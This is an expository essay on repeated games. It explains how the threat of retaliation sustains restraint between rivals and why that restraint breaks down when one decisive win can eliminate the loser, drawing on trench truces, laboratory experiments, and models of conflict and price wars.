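# Why reciprocal restraint breaks down when one decisive win ends the game

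## How the prospect of meeting again sustains restraint

Rivals who could gain by attacking or undercutting each other often hold back. One explanation from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, is that each side expects to meet the other again and fears retaliation. Here, *restraint* means holding back from a move that would gain an advantage at a rival's expense. A *breach* is one side's departure from mutual restraint, and *reciprocity* means answering restraint with restraint and a breach with retaliation.

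Reciprocity can work between parties who dislike each other and have no court to enforce a promise. But it depends on the injured party being able to retaliate, and some contests end in a win so complete that the loser cannot. Patent races, nuclear first strikes and election campaigns are all somewhat like this, and the competition to build the most capable AI systems may be too. This section covers the ordinary case, in which the contest continues.

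### A single meeting

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* illustrates it with two construction firms bidding for a city's contracts. Each can bid high, which protects both firms' margins, or bid low to take the work from the other. Bidding high is restraint, and bidding low is a breach. The numbers below are the first firm's profit, followed by the second's.

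| | Second firm restrains | Second firm breaches |
|---|---|---|
| First firm restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First firm breaches | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The temptation payoff, T, is what a player earns by breaching alone (5). R is the reward for mutual restraint (3), P is the punishment for mutual breach (1), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for restraint that the other side exploits (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists usually also require that 2R exceed T + S, as it does here (6 > 5), so that the players cannot do better than mutual restraint by taking turns exploiting each other.

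If the firms will meet only once, undercutting is the better choice whatever the rival does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the rival bids high, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival bids low. Both firms can work this out, so both undercut and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by bidding high. Promising beforehand to bid high would not help, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs.

### Retaliation as a deterrent

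If the city keeps announcing contracts, a firm that undercuts today has to consider its future profits. How much they matter depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a profit of 10 next quarter is worth 9 now.

The rival's harshest reply to a breach is permanent retaliation. Under what game theorists call the "grim" strategy, the rival shows restraint until somebody breaches, then breaches forever. A firm facing this strategy compares the profits it would earn over time from continued restraint with those it would earn from breaching.

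Restraint throughout: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A breach now, and mutual breach ever after: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Restraint pays at least as well when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the firms' payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At δ = 0.75, restraint is worth 12 and a breach 8, so the threat deters a breach. At δ = 0.25, restraint is worth 4 and a breach about 5.3, so the threat fails. The threat is also credible, because once both sides are breaching, neither gains by being the only one to stop.

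The discount factor can represent either impatience or the chance of another round. If each contract has a probability δ of being followed by another, the firms can expect 1/(1 − δ) contracts in total, and the algebra stays the same. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) explains that a constant chance of ending does little damage to restraint because the expected future is the same however long the game has already run. A last round that everyone knows in advance does more damage, because nobody can punish a breach in that round.

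Under permanent retaliation, a single mistake ends restraint for good. Tit for tat is milder, because a player starts with restraint and then copies whatever the other side did in the previous round. Someone who breaches once and then returns to restraint gains 2 in the first round (5 instead of 3), loses 3 in the second (0 instead of 3) while the victim hits back, and is then forgiven. Such a breach is unattractive only if 3δ is at least 2, so with these payoffs tit for tat requires a discount factor δ of at least two thirds, compared with one half for permanent retaliation. If both sides follow the rule strictly, however, one breach leads them to take turns exploiting each other forever, for an average of 2.5 a round. A patient victim would do better to overlook the first breach and go back to 3, which, as Rasmusen notes, makes the threat to punish less than fully believable.

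Repetition permits many patterns of play besides these two strategies. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that if players care enough about the future and the game is likely enough to continue, almost any pattern that gives each side more than it could secure against rivals trying to punish it can be an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by departing from the pattern alone. Mutual restraint is one such pattern, but constant mutual breach is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor. The theory therefore shows that repetition makes restraint possible, but does not predict that it will happen.

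### Truces in the trenches

The most famous application of this reasoning is to soldiers on the Western Front of the First World War. Robert Axelrod's *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, taken from a 1984 book, draws on a study by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who gathered diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the fifty-seven British divisions. Between the major battles, many opposing units avoided harming each other, an arrangement contemporaries called "live and let live". A British staff officer touring the line was astonished to see German soldiers walking about within rifle range while the British troops took no notice.

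Axelrod treats the battalion, about a thousand men, as the player. Two opposing battalions sat 100 to 400 yards apart, and each could shoot to kill or shoot to miss at any time. Weakening the enemy improved a unit's chances if a major battle came, so in Axelrod's view shooting to kill was the better choice whatever the other side did (T above R and P above S). But both units preferred mutual restraint to trading casualties for no relative gain (R above P). In trench warfare, unlike mobile warfare, the same men faced each other for long periods. Allied commanders had different payoffs from the battalions, because they expected Germany to run out of men first and so counted equal losses as a net gain.

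Many truces began by accident. Both sides brought up rations at the same time after dark, and the fighting died down during that hour. In some places heavy rain stopped the fighting, which did not always resume when the weather cleared. Headquarters punished soldiers who arranged truces by shouting across to the enemy, so the truces that lasted were unspoken. One soldier explained why nobody shelled the crowded road behind the German line: "if you prevent your enemy from drawing his rations, his remedy is simple", meaning that he would stop you from drawing yours.

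Each side deliberately showed that it could hurt the other. German snipers, for example, fired at a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. When one side broke the understanding, the other often retaliated two or three times as heavily. Battalions changed places with their reserves about every eight days, which might have ended the relationship, but the outgoing men briefed the newcomers on the local rules. To look aggressive to headquarters, the guns in some sectors fired every day, but always at the same spot and the same hour, so the enemy could easily avoid the shells.

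The truces survived because senior officers could not tell who was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no-man's-land. Headquarters then ordered raids, in which parties of ten to two hundred men entered the enemy's trenches to kill or capture. These could not be faked this way, because either prisoners or casualties proved that the attack had taken place. After a raid, neither side knew what to expect. Commanders could also set the size of the next raid, so retaliation no longer died down as it had when the men on the spot controlled it. According to Axelrod, the British high command ordered the raids to show the French that it was doing its share, not to end the truces.

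Scholars who have re-examined Ashworth's evidence dispute much of this reading. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, stress Ashworth's estimate that truces held only about a quarter of the time. The game does not explain why most of the front kept fighting, whereas Ashworth attributes it to the type of unit, since truces arose overwhelmingly between non-elite units. Truces also collapsed for reasons other than raids, including tunnelling under enemy trenches and friction between front-line troops and the rest of the army. Breaches were common, although two tit-for-tat players would never commit one. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, likewise finds the mixture of occasional attacks and contained reprisals hard to reconcile with a tit-for-tat equilibrium.

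Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, raises a more basic objection, that the soldiers were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma because holding fire reduced their own danger at once. Gelman and Basbøll (2014), in *When do stories work?*, describe a simpler situation in which the safe course for men on both sides was to stay down and not shoot, and commanders had to force them to do otherwise. If that is right, the soldiers were not tempted to shoot, so they did not need the threat of retaliation to restrain them.

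The objection is convincing for a rifleman, who makes himself a target by firing, but less so for the ration road. Gunners well behind the line ran little immediate risk by shelling it, and the soldier said it was spared because of what the enemy would do in return. Northcott and Alexandrova accept that the soldiers understood reciprocity, but argue that the formal model adds nothing to the history. The trenches are fair evidence that fear of retaliation prevented some kinds of attack in some sectors, but poor evidence that anyone was playing tit for tat.

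### Restraint in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the payoffs that historians have to guess at. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas for money, anonymously, through computer terminals. The "shadow of the future" is the influence of expected later dealings on present behaviour. After each round, somebody rolled a four-sided die in public to decide whether the same pair would play again. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters, depending on the treatment. No two students met in more than one game, and Dal Bó arranged the pairings so that a player's conduct could not influence their later partners indirectly through other players.

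The students chose restraint about 9 per cent of the time in one-shot games, 27 per cent when the chance of another round was one half, and 38 per cent when it was three quarters. These figures cover the fourth paid game of each treatment onwards, when most of the learning was over. Longer games might encourage restraint merely by being longer, so Dal Bó also ran games of fixed length. In the fourth round, players chose restraint 35 per cent of the time if the die might still allow a fifth, compared with 11 per cent if they knew the fourth was the last.

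Dal Bó also tested the threshold itself, using two payoff tables that differed only slightly. T was 100 and S was 10 in both, while R and P were 65 and 35 in the first table and 75 and 45 in the second. The formula (T − R)/(T − P) gives thresholds of about 0.54 and 0.45, so a continuation chance of one half is below the first threshold and above the second. At that chance, both players restrained themselves in 3 per cent of rounds under the first table and 19 per cent under the second. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but restraint was still far from general under the second table.

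Later experiments also found that people often do not show restraint even where theory allows it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. By their seventh repeated game, 14 per cent of players showed restraint in the first round where mutual restraint cannot be an equilibrium in theory, and 49 per cent did so where it can. The chance of continuation had only a small effect in people's first game, but the effect grew as they played more.

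Part of the shortfall comes from doubt about the other player. The threshold formula leaves out S because it is derived for a rival who begins with restraint. A player who is unsure of that must also weigh the loss from being exploited in the first round, and in the pooled data restraint was rarer where that loss was larger. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore apply a stricter test, under which restraint must still be worthwhile if the rival is equally likely to play permanent retaliation or to breach in every round. For the two construction firms, this raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.6. In the seventh game, 16 per cent of players opened with restraint when the conditions failed the stricter test and 56 per cent when they passed it, so many players started with a breach even then.

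### What reciprocity needs

The derivation and the evidence point to four conditions.

1. There is a later meeting. Both sides must think it likely enough that they will face each other again, as battalions in fixed positions did.

2. The victim can see the breach. The algebra assumes that a rival learns of every breach before the next round. In an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette that Dal Bó cites, cooperation fell as players' information about each other's moves became noisier.

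3. The victim can still retaliate. Artillery was much harder to hit than infantry, so gunners had less reason to respect a truce, and the infantry courted them with gifts of food. A decisive win removes the victim's ability to reply altogether.

4. The gain from a breach is smaller than the loss from retaliation. Under permanent retaliation this means that T − R must not exceed δ(R − P)/(1 − δ), the discounted value of all the restraint that the breach destroys. For the construction firms the gain is 2. The loss is 18 at a discount factor of 0.9 and only 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.2.

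## What an outright win does to the threat of retaliation

A contest between rivals can end in three ways. It can end at a point everyone knows beforehand, as when a city announces that it will award ten contracts and then stop building. It can end at random, for reasons unrelated to the rivals' behavior, as when the city unexpectedly runs out of money. Or one rival can end it by winning, as when a firm cuts its prices so low that its competitor goes bankrupt. All three cut short the future in which a rival could retaliate, but they weaken restraint by very different amounts.

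### An end that nobody controls

A random end does the least harm, because it only multiplies the discount factor by the chance of another round. Suppose the two construction firms value the next period at 0.9 of this one, and after each contract there is an 80 per cent chance that the city will offer another. Their effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. With their payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation deters a breach if this factor is at least 0.5, so it still deters one here.

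The threat of retaliation can still sustain restraint if the chance of the game ending varies over time, as Rasmusen points out, provided that chance never becomes too large. But if the game will end at an unknown moment before a fixed deadline, the longest possible future shrinks as the deadline approaches, so the players are in much the same position as if they knew the last round.

Restraint can also break down in a game with no deadline. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give the example of an endless game in which the chance of another round starts close to 1 and falls towards one half without ever reaching it. Mutual restraint gives each player 2, mutual breach gives each 0, and a lone breacher gets 5 while the victim loses 3. The threshold formula gives (5 − 2)/(5 − 0), or 0.6. However slowly the chance of continuing declines, it eventually drops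 below 0.6. Retaliation then stops deterring anyone, and the failure spreads back to the first round. If the lone breacher gets 4 instead, the threshold is 0.5. The chance of continuing always stays above that, so mutual restraint can last if the decline is slow enough. Benoît and Krishna conclude that whether a game is finite or infinite matters less than whether its closing stretch still contains a serious enough threat.

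### An end on a known date

Suppose the city will award exactly ten contracts. No contract follows the tenth, so each firm does better by undercutting on it, whatever its rival does. On the ninth, both firms know that they will undercut each other on the tenth no matter what happens now. Restraint on the ninth therefore brings no later reward, and undercutting brings no extra punishment, so both undercut there too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth contract and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Each firm ends up with a total profit of 10, instead of the 30 it would have earned if both had shown restraint throughout. The firms would also undercut each other on every contract if there were a thousand.

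The argument undermines other threats as well. Rasmusen describes the chain-store paradox, which the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain with shops in 20 towns would like to frighten off competitors by starting a costly price war against the first one that appears. In the twentieth town it has nobody left to frighten, so it will share the market there. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would frighten nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. This is a paradox because most people would expect the chain to fight at first.

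However, backward induction requires each player to be sure that the other is reasoning this way, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on without limit, a condition called common knowledge. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a little doubt can restore restraint for most of a long game. Suppose the first firm is calculating its advantage, but the second thinks there is a small chance, say 10 per cent, that the first plays tit for tat automatically.

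- The first firm has a reputation to protect. If it ever does something that a tit-for-tat player would not do, it reveals that it is calculating. Backward induction then applies to everything that remains, and both sides undercut to the end.

- The second firm has a reason to try restraint. It can bid high until the first firm undercuts it, then undercut forever. Over 100 contracts this earns 200 more than constant mutual undercutting if the rival really does play tit for tat, and costs at most 1 if it does not. With a 10 per cent chance of the former, the expected gain is at least 19.

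- The first firm therefore imitates tit for tat while enough contracts remain. With these payoffs and a 10 per cent chance, the formula in the proof guarantees imitation as long as more than 62 contracts are left. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so restraint may well last longer than this.

The number of rounds in which either firm breaches has an upper limit that depends on the amount of doubt but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game nearly every round is peaceful. Restraint can last even if the second firm knows that its rival is calculating. If the rival isn't sure that the second firm knows, it keeps pretending not to be, and the second firm profits by playing along.

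Some kinds of doubt support restraint less reliably. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who suspect that the other might prefer mutual restraint to exploiting a partner. This suspicion can sustain restraint until near the end, but only if both players have it, and even then constant breach remains a possible equilibrium. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that restraint also becomes possible with a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds.

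Players can also escape backward induction without any uncertainty. Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a long enough finite game can support almost any pattern of play that an endless one can. The main requirement is that a single round has more than one equilibrium, and that each player's payoff differs between them. Cooperation unravels in the prisoner's dilemma because a single round has only one equilibrium.

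Suppose the construction firms can also file hostile lawsuits. If both sue, each loses 2. If only one sues, it earns 0 and the other loses 3. The last contract then has two equilibria, because neither firm gains by changing course alone when both are undercutting (1 each) or when both are suing (−2 each). With two contracts left, the firms can plan to bid high on the first, then undercut on the second if both bid high, or sue if either did not. A firm that undercuts on the first contract gains 2 there but loses 3 on the second, so restraint holds on the first if the discount factor is at least two thirds.

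This arrangement is weak because, after a breach, both firms would rather drop the lawsuits and just undercut each other. If they expect to agree to that, the threat deters neither of them. Benoît and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, studied which outcomes survive when players can renegotiate like this. In a long game, the average payoffs that survive either shrink to a single point or lie along the efficient frontier, where neither side can do better unless the other does worse. Renegotiation therefore does not always destroy restraint, but a punishment that the injured side would gain from carrying out is more believable than one that hurts both sides equally.

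### How people play when they know the last round

In experiments, players usually defect in the last round, as backward induction predicts, but they often show restraint in the first round of longer games, which it does not predict. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants. By the end of each experiment, the rate of first-round restraint was 13 or 14 per cent in two-round games and between 67 and 93 per cent in ten-round games. Last-round restraint was usually rare, whatever the length of the game.

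They then ran an experiment of their own with students at New York University, who played 20 or 30 repeated games, each against a new partner. Each game lasted either four or eight rounds, and the players knew which. In both versions of the game, each player earned 51 points if both showed restraint and 39 if both breached. If only one breached, that player earned 63 and the other 22 in the "easy" version, compared with 87 and 5 in the "difficult" version. The table gives the percentage of players who showed restraint.

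| Game | Belief needed | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29.1 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49.3 | 57.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49.0 | 45.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 79.7 | 88.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

The "belief needed" is the lowest chance of meeting a retaliator at which starting with restraint is worthwhile. Embrey and colleagues calculate it with a formula that assumes, as in Dal Bó and Fréchette's stricter test, that the partner either plays permanent retaliation or always breaches. They chose the payoffs so that the belief needed would be identical in the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game, and first-round restraint was about the same in both. This counts against the common explanation that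 people show restraint in long games because they can't reason backwards through so many rounds. A longer game makes successful restraint more valuable, while the loss from trusting the wrong person stays the same.

With practice, most people settled on a simple plan of showing restraint until a chosen round and breaching from then on. In the easy eight-round game, such a plan could explain 57 per cent of play in the first game and 89 per cent in the last. The best response to someone who will breach in round seven is to breach in round six, so through slow backward induction the breakdown moved earlier by about one round every ten games. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. In the simulations, first-round restraint in the easy eight-round game was still above 80 per cent after long experience, whereas in the other three versions it soon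 fell below 10 per cent.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. In their ten-round games, first-round restraint rose from 36 to 86 per cent as players gained experience, while last-round restraint fell from 14 per cent to zero. But a fixed end still reduces restraint from the first round. In Dal Bó's experiment, 35 per cent of players opened with restraint in games of exactly four rounds, compared with 46 per cent in games of random length with an expected average of four rounds.

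### An end that a player can bring about

A breach that might win the contest outright has a chance of removing the rival who would have punished it. Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, makes this point about firms that can go bankrupt, since a rival on its way out of the market can neither reward nor punish. By contrast, when a contest ends at random or on a known date, a breach does not bring the end any closer, and the victim can still retaliate if there is another round.

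A small change to the construction firms' game shows how much this matters. What follows is a simple illustration and not a result from the literature. Let q be the chance that a breach brings a decisive win before the rival can respond. If it does, the winner earns v in every later period. If it does not, the rival survives and retaliates, and the contest that follows is worth w per period on average. A breach is then worth

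T + δ[qv + (1 − q)w]/(1 − δ),

which is the temptation payoff now plus the discounted value of whichever future follows. Restraint is worth R/(1 − δ), as before. Multiplying both by (1 − δ), restraint holds only if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[qv + (1 − q)w].

If no breach can win outright (q = 0) and a failed breach leads to mutual breach forever (w = P), this becomes R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, the usual condition for permanent retaliation to deter a breach.

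If the firms' payoffs are still T = 5 and R = 3, w is 1, and a firm with the market to itself would earn v = 10, the condition becomes δ ≥ 2/(4 − 9q) as long as q is below 4/9.

| Chance that a breach wins outright (q) | Average payoff per period after a breach | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | none is enough |

The cut-off is q = 2/9, about 22 per cent. At that value, a firm that breaches earns an average of 3 per period afterwards, the same as under restraint. It also collects 5 instead of 3 in the first period, so breaching is better at any discount factor below 1. Above 2/9, breaching pays more both immediately and later, so it is better however much the firm cares about the future.

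When there was a one-in-five chance that the city would run out of money and end the game at random, firms with a discount factor of 0.9 could comfortably deter each other. A one-in-five chance that a breach wins outright raises the required discount factor to 0.91, so the same firms narrowly fail to deter each other.

Most of the increase in the required discount factor comes from the prize rather than from escaping retaliation. If the winner of a decisive victory earned only 3 per period, the same as under mutual restraint, a one-in-five chance of winning would raise the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.56, because the breacher would escape retaliation one time in five but gain nothing else. If the winner earned 10 instead, it would rise to 0.91.

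The general cut-off is q = (R − w)/(v − w), which falls quickly as the prize v grows. It is about 10.5 per cent with v = 20 and about 2 per cent with v = 100. A rival who places an enormous value on winning may therefore be impossible to deter, even if a breach would probably fail. Harsher retaliation helps, but it only affects the breacher if the breach fails. If the survivor could hold the breacher to a loss of 5 per period instead of a profit of 1, the cut-off with v = 10 would rise from 22 to 53 per cent.

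### When retaliation is itself a race to win

So far, we have assumed that a breach that fails to win at once leads to an endless stalemate worth 1 per period. This is generous, because if one firm can bankrupt the other today, presumably either could do it later. The rival would retaliate by trying to do just that, so the punishment would be a race that one firm eventually wins.

Suppose each firm is equally likely to win this race, the winner earns 10 per period from then on, and the loser gets nothing. If the firms care a great deal about the future, the period before somebody wins hardly matters to them, so they value the race at half of 10, or w = 5. This is more than the 3 they get from mutual restraint, so the threat of a race does not deter them, even when the first breach has no chance of winning immediately.

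How close w comes to 5 depends on patience and on how long the race takes. Let h be the chance in each period that the race produces a winner, and let both sides earn P = 1 until it does. Then

w = (1 − δ)P + δ[hv/2 + (1 − h)w].

With h = 0.1, w is about 1.4 at a discount factor of 0.5, 2.9 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. The threat of retaliation is a punishment for impatient players, who give most weight to the lean years of fighting, but an attractive gamble for patient ones. A high discount factor protects restraint in the ordinary game but can therefore undermine it here.

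This result depends on the size of the prize. An even chance of v is worth more than R only if v is more than twice R, so the winner must gain more than the two rivals would have earned together by holding back. In this example, that means more than 6. If bankrupting the competitor brought in only 4 per period, the race would be worth 2 to a patient firm, less than the 3 it earns by holding back, and the threat to start one would still deter it. The force of the threat therefore depends largely on whether winning creates value that peaceful rivals could not have shared, or whether the fighting destroys most of the value.

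### What the illustration assumes

The condition treats q, the chance of winning outright, as fixed and known. In practice q will rise and fall as one side gets ahead, and a player can wait for a good moment to breach. Restraint has to hold even when q is at its highest, so an average of 10 per cent gives little reassurance if q sometimes reaches 30. Rivals may also disagree about q, and an overconfident player who puts it at 30 per cent will breach even if the true figure is 5.

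Several other assumptions make a breach look better than it may be. One is that the winner keeps the prize forever, with no new competitor arriving to contest it. Another is that the contest ruins only the loser. A third is that the players care only about average payoffs, whereas many people would take a safe 3 or 4 over an even chance of 10 or nothing. A cautious player values the race less, so the threat of retaliation is a stronger deterrent.

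One assumption works in the opposite direction. The condition assumes that the rival is certain to hold back, so a player who also holds back receives R in every period. But if one side could win outright by breaching, the other probably could too. A player who holds back then risks elimination, and may breach out of fear even when the prize alone would not be tempting enough.

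## When caring more about the future makes conflict more likely

Patience usually strengthens the threat of retaliation, but it can weaken the threat when retaliation means racing for a decisive win. Economists and political scientists have found the same reversal in several models of war and price competition in which fighting can secure a lasting gain. If a victory today leaves the winner richer or safer for years, a player who cares more about those years has more reason to fight now.

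### Fighting as an investment

Skaperdas and Syropoulos gave an early version of this argument in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (1996). In their model, rivals waste more on conflict when they value the future more, when their resources can grow faster, when they start with more, and when conflict is more effective. Growth probably matters for the same reason as patience, because it raises the later value of anything seized today. The rivals in that model could not settle. In 2000, Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas published a model with a fixed number of periods that allowed settlement, and again found that conflict is more likely when the future matters more.

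McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, extended the argument to a contest with no fixed end. In an example using the numbers from their experiment, two sides compete in every period for a prize worth 100, and each spends 30 per period on arms. If they split the prize peacefully, each is left with 50 − 30 = 20. If they fight, they destroy 30 of that period's prize and the loser is permanently eliminated. The winner is left with 70 − 30 = 40 in that period, then receives the full 100 in every later period without having to arm. The loser gets nothing in return for the 30 it spent on arms and receives nothing in later periods.

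With an even chance of winning, a fight is worth 5 on average in the first period and 50 in each later one, while peace is worth 20 throughout. Fighting therefore costs 15 now and gains 30 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, those later gains are worth 30δ/(1 − δ) today. At δ = 0.2 that is 7.5, too little to justify the cost, but at δ = 0.9 it is 270. The balance tips at one third. In general, if D is the value that a fight destroys and E is the two sides' combined spending on arms per period, fighting pays when

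δ > D/(D + E).

The chances of winning do not appear in this formula. A stronger side can demand a larger share of a peaceful settlement, so unequal strength changes the split without ruling out a deal. But armed peace leaves the two sides only 40 per period to divide, whereas the survivor of a war has 100. If the rivals are patient enough, no division of the 40 gives both as much as they expect from fighting.

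The winner's entire gain from fighting comes from no longer having to buy arms. If someone enforced a treaty under which both sides disarmed, peace would be worth 50 to each and neither would ever gain by fighting. Retaliation cannot enforce such a treaty when a war eliminates the loser, so the peace McBride and Skaperdas describe is a cold war, in which both sides stay armed. This peace becomes more expensive as the sides care more about the future. In an extension where they choose how much to arm and a war destroys half the prize, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles their spending on arms.

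McBride and Skaperdas suggest that this helps explain why civil wars last so long, more than seven years on average since the Second World War. A side might start a war because it misjudges the enemy's strength, but after several years each side should know how strong the other is. The hope of lasting dominance could still keep them fighting. This explanation is plausible, though the length of a war doesn't show what its leaders hoped for.

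### Testing the reversal

McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters, the same values Dal Bó used in his prisoner's dilemma experiment. Each student chose once per game between "split" and "flip", neutral words for settling and fighting. If both split, they each earned 20 points a round until the game ended. If either flipped, the computer picked a winner at random. Students played 12 or 24 games, changing partners each time.

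| Chance of another round | Average points if both split | Average points from a fight | Choices to fight | Games settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Raising the chance of another round from zero to three quarters made Dal Bó's students more restrained, but it more than doubled the rate of fighting in this experiment. Settlements became rare because one student could start a fight alone.

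Nearly all of the increase came as the chance of another round rose from zero to one half. The further rise from 63 to 66 per cent was not statistically significant, although a fight was worth nearly twice as much as a settlement in the longest games. Of the 72 students, 39 fought more often at both of the higher chances than in one-round games, and five never fought. A dislike of risk or of unequal outcomes could explain why many people settled when fighting was worth more on average.

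The experiment left out much of what makes real rivalries dangerous. Settlements were binding for the rest of the game, so nobody had to worry about a later betrayal. If one student chose to fight, both ended up in the same fight whatever the other chose, so striking first gave no advantage. The results show that many people will gamble on a lasting advantage when the odds favour it, but they provide little evidence about fear or mistrust.

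### When heavier arms do more damage

In the McBride and Skaperdas model, a war destroys the same amount however heavily the two sides are armed. Smith, Houser and colleagues (2014) object in *The Costs of Conflict* that this makes a fist fight as destructive as a tank battle. In their model, every unit of arms adds to the destruction, so heavier arms increase the losses from war as well as the expense of maintaining peace.

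In the experiment, players competed for a prize of 100 per round and bought arms at 10 a unit. Players who kept an armed peace had to buy arms again every round, while those who fought paid only once. In one version, a fight permanently reduced the prize by 10 for each unit held by either side. Suppose both sides buy two units. Peace gives each of them 50 − 20 = 30 per round. A fight reduces the prize to 60, so an even chance of winning it is also worth 30 per round, minus a single payment of 20 for arms. Peace is therefore better by 20 in total, however many rounds the game lasts.

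In the other version, a fight destroyed 10 of the prize no matter how many arms each side had. If each side again has two units of arms, a fight is worth 45 per round minus a single payment of 20, which is more than peace is worth in any game of two or more rounds.

Smith and colleagues ran the experiment with 108 students at George Mason University, with a three-quarters chance of another round. Students chose conflict 72.4 per cent of the time when the damage was fixed, and 37.5 per cent when it grew with their arms. When damage grew with arms, raising the price of arms to 30 a unit increased the rate of conflict to 55 per cent. Students bought fewer arms at the higher price, so a war would have done less damage, but each unit of arms they needed to keep the peace cost more.

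The link between arms and damage may not have caused the difference. Where damage grew with arms, and arms were cheap, students bought about three units each, so a typical fight would have destroyed about 60 of the 100, compared with 10 in the other version. Students may have avoided fighting simply because it would have been much more destructive. The experiment also did not vary the chance of another round, so it did not test the effect of patience.

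In theory, damage that grows with arms weakens the reversal but does not always remove it. In the example, peace remains better over any number of rounds because arms cost only 10 a unit. At any higher price, fighting is again the better choice if the game is long enough. It also matters how long the damage lasts. In the McBride and Skaperdas model, the full prize returns in the next period, so the destruction matters little to a patient player. If the damage lasts as long as the victory, a more patient player gives more weight to both.

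### Price wars that end in bankruptcy

Wiseman found a particularly strong form of the reversal in markets where firms can drive each other out of business. Each firm in his model has a level of financial strength that everyone can see. This level changes randomly each period, with probabilities that depend on the firm's profits, and a firm whose strength runs out goes bankrupt and never returns. The main result rests on four assumptions.

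- Firms that share the highest available profit do not go bankrupt.

- Any firm can start a price war that may bankrupt its rivals and that it has some chance of surviving.

- Strength keeps moving over its whole range, so every firm will sooner or later be much stronger than its rivals.

- No new firm can enter.

Let M be the profit of a monopolist, C the largest total profit that n firms can earn together, and α the chance of winning a price war that a firm can guarantee itself when it is at its strongest and its rivals are at their weakest. The condition for collusion to fail is

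αM > C/n.

In Wiseman's model, a firm at its peak may expect more from a price war than from an equal share of the collusive profit. Wiseman proved that if this holds for every possible number of firms, and the firms are patient enough, every equilibrium involves a price war that lasts until at most one firm is left. The war ends within a time that is negligible compared with how far ahead the firms look.

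Suppose two firms can earn 10 per period between them, a monopolist would also earn 10, and a firm at its peak has a 70 per cent chance of winning a price war. The firm that is strong now can expect about 7 per period from a war, so it will not accept less. Its rival will later become the strong one and be able to demand 7 as well. The two demands add up to 14, but there is only 10 to share. The weak firm would promise the strong one a large share forever, but it would break that promise once it became strong itself. The strong firm knows this, so it attacks before its advantage fades. If the firms could commit to future prices, they could avoid the war.

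The argument depends on patience because a price war means losses now in exchange for monopoly profits later. For moderately patient firms, Wiseman gives one example in which more patience makes collusion possible and another in which it makes collusion impossible. Such firms can also adapt. In one case, they cannot sustain an equal split of the profit but can sustain an arrangement that always gives 90 per cent to whichever firm is stronger. In another, they charge the monopoly price while equally strong and fight whenever one gets ahead.

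Some historical price wars fit this description. In the 1820s, the Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, fought another steamboat company for the traffic between New Jersey and Manhattan. At one point it charged passengers nothing and gave them a free dinner. The other company had far fewer resources and collapsed. But Wiseman acknowledges that in many more industries several firms coexist for long periods, so at least one of the model's assumptions must often fail. In the 1880s, for example, bankruptcy did not remove American railroads from competition. The courts relieved bankrupt lines of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business.

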